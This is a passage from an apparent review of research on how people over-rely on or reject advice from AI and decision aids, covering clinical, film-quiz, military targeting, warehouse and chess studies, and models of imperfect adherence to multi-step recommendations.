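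Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the labels. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, the instructions did not warn them that the classification might be unreliable, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. These points justify their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

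### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An operator who can't check advice can sometimes decline to answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. In the preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely declined to answer once they had access to AI advice. In five online experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

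The researchers chose the questions because the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. They also tried three stronger models, which often answered correctly on all but the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often AI models give them.

In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, with 35% declined without AI and 1% with it.

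In the second study, participants without AI or any payment for accuracy got 28% of the questions right, answered "I don't know" to 17% and got 55% wrong. With AI, they got 10% right, answered "I don't know" to 1% and got 89% wrong. Of the 34 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, 16 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" answers and 18 to the fall in right answers. The AI therefore led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would have declined to answer.

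Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the two experiments where they were reminded of this before every question, participants with AI declined 8% and 7% of questions, up from 2% and 1%. Participants under the same payment rule but without AI declined about 40%. Most people in either group would have done better to decline more often, since a question is worth answering only if the chance of being right is above one half.

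Participants could check the advice against their own memory of the film. They may also have looked elsewhere online, but the researchers did not record whether they did. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right. In that case, giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know" would often be sensible.

### Do people defer more when checking is harder?

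These experiments differ in what they varied and in what participants could use to check the advice.

| Task | What the researchers varied | What participants could check against |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Whether the advice was right | The image |
| Brain aneurysms | Whether the AI was present and whether it was right | The scan |
| Breast-imaging reports | Whether the risk estimate was right | A written description of the findings |
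| Autism referrals | Whether the aid was present and whether it was right | The full case notes |
| Heart sounds | How reliable the aid was, and whether physicians answered first | The sound |
| Fictitious drug | The label on each patient, and whether the drug worked | Recoveries, one patient at a time |
| Film questions | Whether AI advice was available, whether it appeared automatically, and payment | Memory, and possibly other sources |

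These studies show that people follow wrong advice even when they have evidence against it. They do not directly test whether people do so more often when the aid has much more information than they do, because none of the studies varied how much of the data participants could see or how hard the advice was to check.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, states that people are more likely to defer to an AI's output the harder it is to corroborate. The review cites another work for this and describes no experiment, so the claim is weaker evidence than its confident wording suggests.

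Comparisons between junior and senior clinicians give some indirect support to the idea that people follow wrong advice less often when they can check it more easily. In the experiment by Atman and colleagues, junior and senior residents read the same reports, but the senior residents knew more about breast imaging and so could check the estimates more easily. They were much less likely to follow the wrong ones. More experienced clinicians also made fewer errors in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. However, researchers can't assign experience at random, and experienced clinicians may also be more willing to contradict a machine even when they have found nothing wrong with its advice.

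Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking could explain why AI has helped doctors more with some tasks than others. A radiologist can easily check a spot that a program marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes that the physicians could not tell when to accept its advice, but the trial did not test this explanation.

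Skitka's cockpit experiments showed that people sometimes follow wrong advice even when they can check it in seconds. If people defer more when advice is harder to check, that adds to this tendency.

### Other reasons for following wrong advice

People may follow advice because it saves them effort. If so, giving them a reason to make more effort should help, and payments did help in the film experiments. In the first experiment with a reminder before every question, participants who could earn or lose money asked for AI advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those who could not, and their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%. Paid participants without AI were right 27% of the time, however, so small payments closed only part of the gap. Payment may also have made participants more suspicious of the advice as well as more willing to think, so saved effort is only one possible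 explanation.

Operators may also follow wrong advice because the aid has been right before. The mammography and heart-sound experiments both began with good advice, but neither had a comparison group whose aid performed badly from the start, so they can't show how much the early success mattered. In the fictitious-drug experiments, the doctors followed the AI's labels without any information about its past performance. In the first of these experiments, doctors who rated the AI as more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than those who rated it as less reliable.

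In some cases, people's expectations of an aid seem to affect whether they follow its wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), students classified tissue samples that they could see for themselves, with suggestions from an AI. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less inclined to follow its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing.

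Using AI can also make people more confident, even when it makes them less accurate. In the film experiment that measured confidence, participants who weren't paid for accuracy rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, though they were right far less often with it. (The preprint's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", but by these figures it rose to about two and a half times its original level.) In the autism study, clinicians were about as confident when the aid had misled them as when it was right, averaging 1.40 with wrong suggestions and 1.31 with right ones on a scale from 0 to 2. A hospital therefore can't use a clinician's confidence to tell which decisions need a second look. Because participants gave these ratings after they had decided, the results don't show that confidence causes people to follow wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues say that their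 own results can't distinguish between trust in the AI, a sense that committing to an answer has fewer downsides, and fluent wording that stops people from noticing their doubts.

Much of this may apply to advice in general. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Knowing about AI does not necessarily protect people either, since wrong advice also misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course.

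### Are laboratory error rates realistic?

Sánchez objects that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than radiologists would see in practice. The rate of wrong suggestions greatly affects the total number of mistakes. If operators follow 80% of wrong advice, a system that is wrong in 30% of cases leads to 24 mistakes per 100 cases, while one that is wrong in 2% leads to fewer than two.

The objection applies less to the share of wrong advice that people follow. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so experiments with many errors could understate how readily people follow a system that rarely fails. The students in Skitka's study, for example, followed most of the wrong recommendations of an aid that was right 94% of the time. But clinicians may check advice less carefully in an experiment than at work because they know that no patients will be affected.

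Some systems in clinical use also make many errors. Sánchez cites an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis. Over 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. The published rates imply that it misclassified about one stay in five, not far below the 12 in 40 in the mammography experiment. Staff might well learn to ignore such alerts, so a high error rate does not necessarily mean that people follow most of the wrong advice.

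The best evidence for the objection comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also describes. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 for standard reading), as they would have been if readers had been trusting the AI when it missed cancers.

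So the benefit of right advice can outweigh the harm of wrong advice when the system is good and the readers are experts. But these results do not show how often the Swedish radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong, because a system that makes few errors can improve screening overall even if its users accept most of those errors.

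## When do operators reject sound advice because they cannot follow its reasons?

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game went against conventional wisdom, and Go masters at first dismissed it as a mistake. The move proved correct and important, and AlphaGo won the game. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an essay on military command, uses the move to illustrate how AI systems may one day give commanders good advice that looks bad to the people best qualified to judge it.

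If AlphaGo had been advising a human master instead of choosing its own moves, the master might well have rejected move 37. The master's expertise would then have caused under-reliance.

### Why good advice can look wrong

An aid can improve an expert's decisions only if it sometimes disagrees with the expert, who will then think it is wrong. Suppose a doctor makes the right yes/no decision in 80% of cases and judges a system by comparing its answers with their own. A system that is never wrong will agree with the doctor 80% of the time, so the doctor will conclude that it is 80% accurate. A system that is right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's, will seem 77% accurate, because both will be right in 76% of cases and both wrong in 1%.

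In the remaining 23% of cases, the system is right 19 times for every 4 times the doctor is. The doctor should therefore accept most advice that looks wrong, and override it only in the kinds of cases where they are right more than 95% of the time. Feeling sure isn't a good enough reason to override the system, because the masters who dismissed move 37 may have felt sure too.

Advice can also look wrong because the system has a fact that the operator hasn't seen. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert for a patient who looks well may accept it once she sees the laboratory result behind it. More data wouldn't have helped the Go masters, who could already see the whole board but lacked the calculation that showed the move was good.

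Hill and Blair propose as a general rule that the more creative an AI's judgement is, the harder it is for people to understand at first. They support this with examples rather than measurements, all of them cases where the strange move turned out well. Two games after move 37, AlphaGo lost to Lee after playing several moves that looked wrong and were in fact mistakes. An operator who had learned from move 37 to accept strange advice would have accepted those moves too.

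### Soldiers and a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested how soldiers respond to an AI system that recommends targets. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated scenarios in which participants assess target intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts.

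*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI aid. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The team found no evidence of automation bias.

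The researchers also tested whether more information would change this. In the second experiment, they added three pieces of source data to the scenarios, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the human and AI sources. The abstract more cautiously concludes that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

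Participants seem to have wanted reasons from the AI, but they were willing to accept a human analyst's conclusion without them. This suggests that they did not object to unexplained advice in general. They may have assumed that the analyst had good reasons, or that a person would be held responsible for a mistake.

The results show aversion to the aid compared with a human source, which is different from rejecting sound advice. Suppose that half of the strikes each source recommends are sound, and that soldiers approve 70% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 60% of those that the aid recommends. The soldiers are averse to the aid by this measure, but at least 10 of every 60 strikes they approve on its advice are unsound, so they could also be over-relying on it.

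The result for explanations has the same problem. If extra detail raised approval of the aid's strikes from 60% to 70%, the ten additional approvals per 100 could be for sound strikes, unsound ones, or a mixture. The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay compare approval by source but do not separate sound recommendations from unsound ones. The experiments therefore show that explanations can make soldiers less reluctant to use an aid, but this is an improvement only if the aid's advice is good or the soldiers get better at spotting its errors. According to the comment on Schneier's blog, soldiers who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes, so approval depended partly on factors unrelated to the quality of the intelligence.

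Accounts of real targeting suggest much less resistance. Fortune (2024) reported claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that they spent only seconds on each person listed by an AI system called Lavender, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify the claims. The Conversation quotes the Israeli military's response that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' accounts are accurate, workload is one possible reason for the contrast. The officers described a list too long to check properly, while the soldiers in the experiments judged scenarios knowing that researchers were studying their answers.

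The Australian Army Research Centre reports that in another set of military experiments, AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, for better or worse, apparently because they were confident in what they could perceive for themselves.

### Overrides at work

In a field experiment that Kesavan and Kushwaha published in 2020, merchants at a retailer of automotive replacement parts overrode a data-driven decision tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, report these figures and add that overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were in a growth stage but reduced it for products in decline.

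The likely explanation is that merchants have private information about the market. This information matters more for growing products, because their short sales histories give the tool little data. Declining products have long histories, which the tool can use better than merchants can. The retailer might have done better to let merchants override the tool only for growth-stage products than to ban overrides or allow them for all products.

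Judges differ in a similar way. Many of the judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), cited by Guo and Spiess, did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better. Banning overrides would lose the contribution of that minority. A court could identify these judges by checking each judge's record, since the average might hide them.

None of these figures show that the merchants or judges rejected advice because they couldn't follow its reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe several other causes. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses packed some orders into smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress. They also sometimes chose larger boxes, possibly because these were easier to pack. Doctors reordered their tasks to group similar ones, which saved them the effort of switching but may have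 made them less productive in the long run. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output, which suggests that some overrides come from a wish for control.

Explaining the algorithm's reasons would do little about most of these cases. Alibaba's researchers instead identified the orders for which workers were more than 50% likely to overrule the algorithm and changed the recommended box size. Workers then overruled the algorithm 19.3% less often and spent 4.5% less time packing.

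### Why an operator may never learn how good a system is

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) showed that even a rational operator may never learn from experience that strange advice is often right. In their model, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise, a machine recommends whether to act, for example by taking a biopsy. The operator then decides, and sees how the machine performed only if they act. A doctor who declines to take the biopsy does not learn whether the patient had cancer. In some situations, the operator never discovers the machine's true performance, and there is always some chance that they will overrule it.

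As a simpler example, suppose a machine sometimes recommends a biopsy for patients whom the doctor considers healthy. The doctor thinks the machine is equally likely to be good or poor. If it is good, 30% of these patients have cancer, and if it is poor, 2% do. The doctor therefore puts the chance of cancer at 16%, halfway between the two.

If the doctor estimates a 16% chance of cancer but thinks a biopsy is worthwhile only above 20%, they will decline it. Without the biopsy, they learn nothing about the machine, so they will make the same estimate for the next such patient and decline again. This can go on indefinitely, even if the machine is good and nearly a third of the patients have cancer.

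Ten biopsies would give strong evidence of whether the machine is good or poor. With a good machine, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten would find cancer, compared with 18% for a poor one. But a doctor who considers only the patient in front of them has no reason to take the first biopsy. Their record would look like algorithm aversion, even though they are neither prejudiced against machines nor careless with evidence. De Véricourt and Gurkan offer their model as an alternative to algorithm aversion in explaining such behavior.

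In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, declining to act on a system's advice can keep people from discovering that the system is good. The doctors in the fictitious-drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues had the opposite problem, because acting on the advice made it harder to discover that the system was bad.

Some evidence does arrive later. A patient with an untreated cancer will usually come back with symptoms, and a hospital that tracks these patients can tell the doctor what happened to them. The hospital can also test the machine on old cases in which every patient had a biopsy. A commander who rejects a strike may have no such evidence, because nobody may ever find out whether the building held fighters.

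### Acting on a strategy nobody understands

Hill and Blair argue that military commanders may have to act on advice they cannot understand. They expect robots, cyber operations and electronic warfare to make battles faster and more complex, and they expect AI systems to find strategies people would miss. The most original strategies would be the hardest to understand. An AI could supply a plausible explanation that had little to do with its actual calculation, and a commander short of time could not tell the difference. Commanders would have to accept advice they did not understand or risk losing to an enemy who accepted such advice.

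They do not think teaching commanders to be more sceptical would solve the problem, because scepticism takes time. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed their decisions by questioning the system's logic.

Hill and Blair's example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Grant planned to leave his army's supply line and march deep into enemy territory. General Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair point out that Sherman knew Grant and trusted him. They want commanders to come to trust AI systems in a similar way, through experience and testing rather than explanation.

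Part of their proposal is to have several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the systems agreed. If they disagreed, people would investigate. This check is modeled on field artillery, where crews fire only after independent calculations match.

This check is less reliable when the systems make the same errors. Two systems that are each wrong in 10% of yes/no cases will both be wrong in only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but in as many as 10% if their errors coincide. Systems that learned from the same war games might well share mistakes. The check could also block the strategies that Hill and Blair want commanders to use. If only the best system finds a brilliant move, the others will recommend something else, and the decision will go to people who cannot understand the move either.

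A more basic objection is that experience with a system cannot show that its advice is sound in a new kind of situation. If a system has given 300 right answers and no wrong ones, a standard statistical rule puts its error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the previous 300, but a campaign without precedent has no earlier cases of its kind.

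Modern War Institute (2026) describes machine learning as reliable only in conditions consistent with those in training. Even a change of background colour could make a face-recognition algorithm less accurate. Brookings adds that well-defined problems with plentiful data are rare in war. Go is such a problem because its rules never change, the winner is clear, and a program can play against itself as many times as needed.

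An unfamiliar situation changes what an expert should conclude from a disagreement with the system. In the earlier example, the system was right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, so the system was right in 83% of their disagreements. If an unfamiliar situation lowers the system's accuracy to 60% but the doctor's stays at 80%, the system will be right in only 27% of their disagreements.

But a commander's judgement also rests on past experience, which may be just as poor a guide to a new situation. Sherman's training led him to expect that Grant's plan would fail. If novelty reduces the commander's accuracy to 60% as well, the commander and the system are each right in half of their disagreements. The objection is therefore a good reason not to accept a strange plan on the system's record alone, but not a reason to think the commander's instinct is any safer.

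Another article from the Modern War Institute argues that last-minute human overrides in combat are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because time is short, information is incomplete and decisions are often irreversible. A commander who has only a few minutes and cannot understand a system's plan is badly placed to judge whether it is sound or the result of a malfunction. If the article is right, armies should decide in advance where to use a system, based on tests in similar conditions.

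### What makes operators accept or reject advice?

High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to follow an AI, as they did in *Black Box Warfare*. Yet in the simulated flights that Aviation Today described, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, which would also be a high-stakes decision in a real flight. This may be because shutting down the engine looked cautious, whereas approving a strike that would kill civilians did not. If so, high stakes push operators towards whichever choice they could more easily defend afterwards, and whether this leads to over-reliance or under-reliance depends on what the aid recommends. An experiment could test this by having the same aid recommend a strike in some scenarios and holding fire in others.

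Moral responsibility may have a similar effect. A soldier who approves a strike on an aid's advice may feel solely responsible, whereas an officer who advised it would share the responsibility and could be questioned and blamed. This could explain why participants wanted more detail from the aid, but so could doubts about its accuracy. Moral weight does not always make people cautious, however. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, states that automation bias is particularly strong when people oversee decisions about fairness that directly involve others.

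Expertise can help people recognise wrong advice, but it can also make them too confident to accept right advice. The senior radiology residents studied by Atman and colleagues resisted wrong estimates and still did well when the estimate was right. West Point cadets also had better calibrated trust in an algorithm than members of the public. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2019 laboratory study by Logg and colleagues in which experts were especially likely to follow their own judgement over an algorithm's advice. The residents were experts in the exact task they faced, whereas a merchant with long experience of growing products may feel just as expert about declining ones.

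According to *AI, Meet Human*, every mistake that people perceive in a machine makes them more likely to reject its advice. The mistake doesn't have to be real. The doctor in the earlier example would think 20% of a perfect system's answers were wrong, and could trust it less after each one.

Noticing errors can also be useful. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid make errors checked its advice more. If operators can check the advice, suspicion may do little harm, because sound advice will usually pass. Operators who can't check it can only accept or reject it, so the same suspicion is more likely to lead them to reject sound advice. A hospital could reduce this risk by telling nurses which of the alerts they rejected turned out to be right.

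## Why can sound advice fail when a person carries it out?

A recommendation is often the first step of a plan, and it may be the best first step only if the operator carries out every later step as the system would. An operator who accepts the first step without knowing the reasons for it may not know what to do next.

Suppose the sepsis program recommends giving a patient less fluid than usual, because its plan is to then give a drug, an hour later, that raises blood pressure. The nurse gives the smaller volume, but when the hour is up, a doctor who doesn't know about the plan follows the ward's habit of waiting to see whether the fluid works. The patient has had neither the usual volume of fluid nor the drug. The program's plan and the ward's habit may both be reasonable, but combining them this way could be worse than using either one alone.

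Chess players have the same trouble with chess engines, programs that play far better than any person. According to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), players commonly take an engine's move as a recommendation and then find they can't follow it up.

### A plan with two steps

Suppose the ward's habit yields a result of 0.6. The program's plan yields 1 if staff follow both of its steps and 0 if they follow only the first. At each step, staff follow the advice with probability θ (theta) and otherwise keep to habit. With probability 1 − θ they reject the first step and get 0.6, and with probability θ² they follow both steps and get 1. Otherwise they follow only the first step and get nothing, so

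expected result = θ² + 0.6(1 − θ)

The result is 0.76 at θ = 0.8, which is better than habit, but only 0.55 at θ = 0.5, which is worse. The plan does better than habit only if θ is above 0.6, and the result is lowest, at 0.51, when θ is 0.3. If staff had been ignoring the program, persuading them to follow it three times in ten would make the result worse.

The harm comes from changing course midway. If staff decided once, at the start, whether to follow the whole plan, and followed it half the time, the expected result would be 0.8 instead of 0.55.

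It also matters which step operators follow more often. If they follow the first step 90% of the time and the second 40%, the result is 0.42, compared with 0.72 if the rates are reversed. The information gap could easily produce the worse pattern, because the first step may be a plain instruction on a screen while the second depends on how the patient responds. Persuading operators to accept the first step without preparing them for the second can therefore make results worse.

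### The adherence model

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analyse this problem for plans of any length. Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the situation the person faces next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The baseline policy is what the operator does by habit, the recommended policy is what the system advises, and the effective policy is what actually happens:

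effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The adherence level θ runs from 0, where the operator always keeps to habit, to 1, where the operator always follows the advice.

In one example, the advised plan leads to a situation that the operator would normally never enter, such as treating a patient with a newly introduced drug. The operator has poor habits in that situation, which never mattered before. With one choice of numbers, following the plan perfectly is worth 0.55, while following habit is worth 0.50. The operator must follow each step with a probability above 0.95 to do better than habit. If that probability is about 0.48, the plan's value falls to 0.27.

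They prove that even rare departures from a plan can do unlimited harm. For any θ between 0 and 1, and any amount of harm, there is a decision problem in which a plan that would be best under perfect adherence does at least that much worse than habit. In the two-step example, at θ = 0.95, staff follow only the first step in 4.75% of cases. If each of these cases yields −10 instead of 0, the expected result is 0.46, and if each yields −100, it is −3.8.

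This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show that such problems are common. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations, the losses were smaller and depended heavily on the operator's habit. In a simplified drug-dosing problem, the best plan gave low doses to healthier patients and high doses to sicker ones. Recommending this plan without allowing for imperfect adherence lost up to 6.5% of the achievable result if the doctor's habit was always to give a low dose, at most 1% if it was a medium dose, and almost nothing if it was a high dose. In a machine-repair problem, the largest loss was 13.3% when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, and 4.0% under a more sensible habit.

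The problem disappears when decisions don't affect one another. If a doctor makes a single decision about each of many unrelated patients, the best decision is also the best advice, whatever the adherence rate θ. Imperfect adherence then reduces the benefit of the advice but gives no reason to change it.

The model leaves out some ways people depart from advice. An operator may try to follow a recommendation and get it wrong, which is neither following it nor keeping to habit. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by letting the person's action depend in any way on the advice and the situation. For example, a driver may accelerate somewhat more or less than recommended. Adherence can also change over the course of a plan. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick and Carpenter (2026) model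 patients whose willingness to follow today's treatment advice depends on earlier recommendations and whether they followed them.

### Recomputing the advice

If designers know θ and the operator's habits, they can compute the best advice by working backwards from the last step. At each step, they assume that the operator will follow a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise act as usual, and they pick the recommendation with the best average result, using the values already computed for later steps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this amounts to solving an ordinary decision problem with altered rewards and probabilities, so it needs no new methods.

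In the two-step example, the plan is worth θ rather than 1 once staff have taken the first step, so recommending it makes sense only if θ is above 0.6.

The system may also have a second plan that is less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose it yields only 0.8 if staff follow both steps, but still yields 0.6 if they follow just the first. Its expected result is 0.6 + 0.2θ².

| Adherence θ | Habit | Ambitious plan | Forgiving plan |
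|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The forgiving plan is better when θ is below 0.75, and the ambitious plan is better above it. In the model, recomputed advice can never do worse than habit, because the system can always recommend what the operator would do anyway. Raising adherence can make results worse, but only if designers don't adjust the advice to it.

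Designers will rarely know θ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest plausible value gives the best guaranteed result. If θ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, a designer following this rule would choose the forgiving plan, which guarantees 0.65 instead of 0.55 but yields 0.11 less than the other plan if θ turns out to be 0.9.

Records of past decisions only partly reveal θ, because when the advice matches what the operator usually does, nobody can tell whether the operator followed it. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that learn adherence over repeated rounds and let it differ by situation and by recommendation. One of them can also give advice only at critical steps, since there is no reason to advise an expert who is already doing well or an operator who is very unlikely to listen.

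### Chess lines that people can't follow

A chess engine scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, assuming that both sides will play the best moves from then on. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) estimates how likely players of different strengths are to find those moves.

The estimate depends on the gap between the best move and the second best. The larger the gap, the easier the best move is to find:

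probability of finding the best move = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/Δ₀))

Δ₀ measures how large a gap must be for a player to notice it. Barthelemy set it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. If the gap is 50 centipawns at every move, a beginner has a 62% chance of finding each best move, but a 2% chance of finding eight in a row. An expert has a 95% chance of finding all eight.

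The study measures the difficulty of a line of eight half-moves (four by each side) by its entropy, in bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of finding the whole line, so a player has a 1 in 16 chance of finding a 4-bit line. Barthelemy treats 4 bits as about the most that people can manage.

The roughly 9,500 positions came from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 64 to 1 in 128. For experts, it started near 4 bits and was often lower in the middle of the game. Even for experts, entropy often exceeded 4 bits when the score was close to level, and 64% of positions had a score within 100 centipawns of zero. For beginners and intermediate players, it often exceeded 4 bits even when one side was several pawns ahead.

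These figures rest on assumptions about how players behave, since nobody tested real players. The measure also exaggerates the practical problem. If two moves are equally good, the formula gives a player only a 50% chance of finding "the best" one, although either would do. Entropy is therefore highest where a wrong choice matters least. A better measure would count how much a player loses by departing from the engine's recommended moves.

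### Programs that leave their partner a playable position

Hamade and colleagues measured such losses by building chess programs to play alongside a weaker partner. In their "tag team" format, each side has a strong player and a weak one who can't consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it. The strong program must therefore avoid positions that only it can handle, while still playing well enough to win.

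The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their colleagues trained it on human games after finding that weakening a strong engine did not make it choose the moves weaker people choose (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). The version used in most of the tag-team games imitated players at about the 20th percentile on a popular chess site. The usual strong partner was Leela, an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

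Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela. The first searches ahead using only Maia's predictions. The second looks two half-moves ahead and averages over who might make them. The third is a version of Leela trained further in games with Maia as a partner. All three scored more than 50% against teams led by Leela, counting a draw as half a win. The second did best, at 66.5%, even though it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

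The program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's. They lowered the probability of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. The 0.84-point difference between the weak partners was four times the 0.21-point difference between the program and Leela.

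Part of that gap came from setting traps for the opposing team's weak player, which has no equivalent in a hospital. Hamade and colleagues separated this effect from help to a partner and found that this program also helped its own partner, but the specially trained version of Leela did not clearly do so. In a second format, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses the move. The most successful program in that format made its partner's moves slightly worse and seems to have won by hindering its opponents.

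The programs also had to suit their partner. When the researchers replaced Maia with imitations of 23 individual players, a program built for a typical player of similar strength still beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23, but its median score fell to 53.3%. Programs built for Maia lost when paired with a weak partner that played in a completely different style.

These partners were all programs, but *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 20 people over 600 games. The assistant chose the move with the best expected result, assuming the player would continue as people of that strength usually do. It estimated this result using a model trained on 256 million positions from online games. The assistant's interventions significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill players,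 they worked as well as moves from Stockfish, a leading chess engine, presumably because strong players can follow up more of Stockfish's moves correctly.

People also build on some partners' actions better than others' in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), people who played a card straight after a hint from one AI partner failed 30.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% and 8.3% for two other AI partners. Players must work out what a hint implies for their next action, which is similar to the task of carrying out a recommendation, although a hint is not itself a recommendation.

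A single piece of strong advice can still help a player who couldn't have planned it. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, let a very strong engine make occasional moves for a much weaker one, over a million games per setting. One strong move at a random moment added nothing, with an average score of 0.512 compared with 0.515 without help. One well-timed move raised the score to 0.705. The program chose the moment by estimating how the weak engine would fare after the strong move, and this estimate included the weak engine's later mistakes.

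### Packing boxes at Alibaba

The field experiment at Alibaba's warehouses tested whether adjusting advice to how people are likely to depart from it works outside games. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers departed from the packing algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. The researchers attribute some departures to information the algorithm lacked and others to complexity, where workers couldn't or didn't want to carry out the instructions exactly. An algorithm can find an arrangement that just fits a small box, but a worker who can't reproduce it has to start again with a larger one.

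The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or to the new one, which changed its instructions in advance for packages that workers seemed likely to move to a larger box. The 19.3% fall in overrides and the 4.5% fall in packing time apply only to these packages. Workers switched them to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm and 29.5% of the time under the old one.

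Workers could have followed the new instructions more often simply because they were easier to follow, so the time saved is better evidence that the change helped. Under the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so many of the adjusted instructions probably specified a larger box than workers needed. Larger boxes use more cardboard and take up more space in a van, and warehouse managers have to weigh this against the time saved.

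### When the aid fails midway

An operator who follows every instruction can still be left with an unfinished plan if the aid stops working. In the two-step example, suppose staff always follow the program, but with probability q it fails before the second step and they return to habit. The ambitious plan is then worth 1 − q, so it beats habit only if q is below 0.4. Longer plans are more likely to be interrupted. If a plan has ten steps and a 5% chance of interruption before each step after the first, staff will complete it only 63% of the time.

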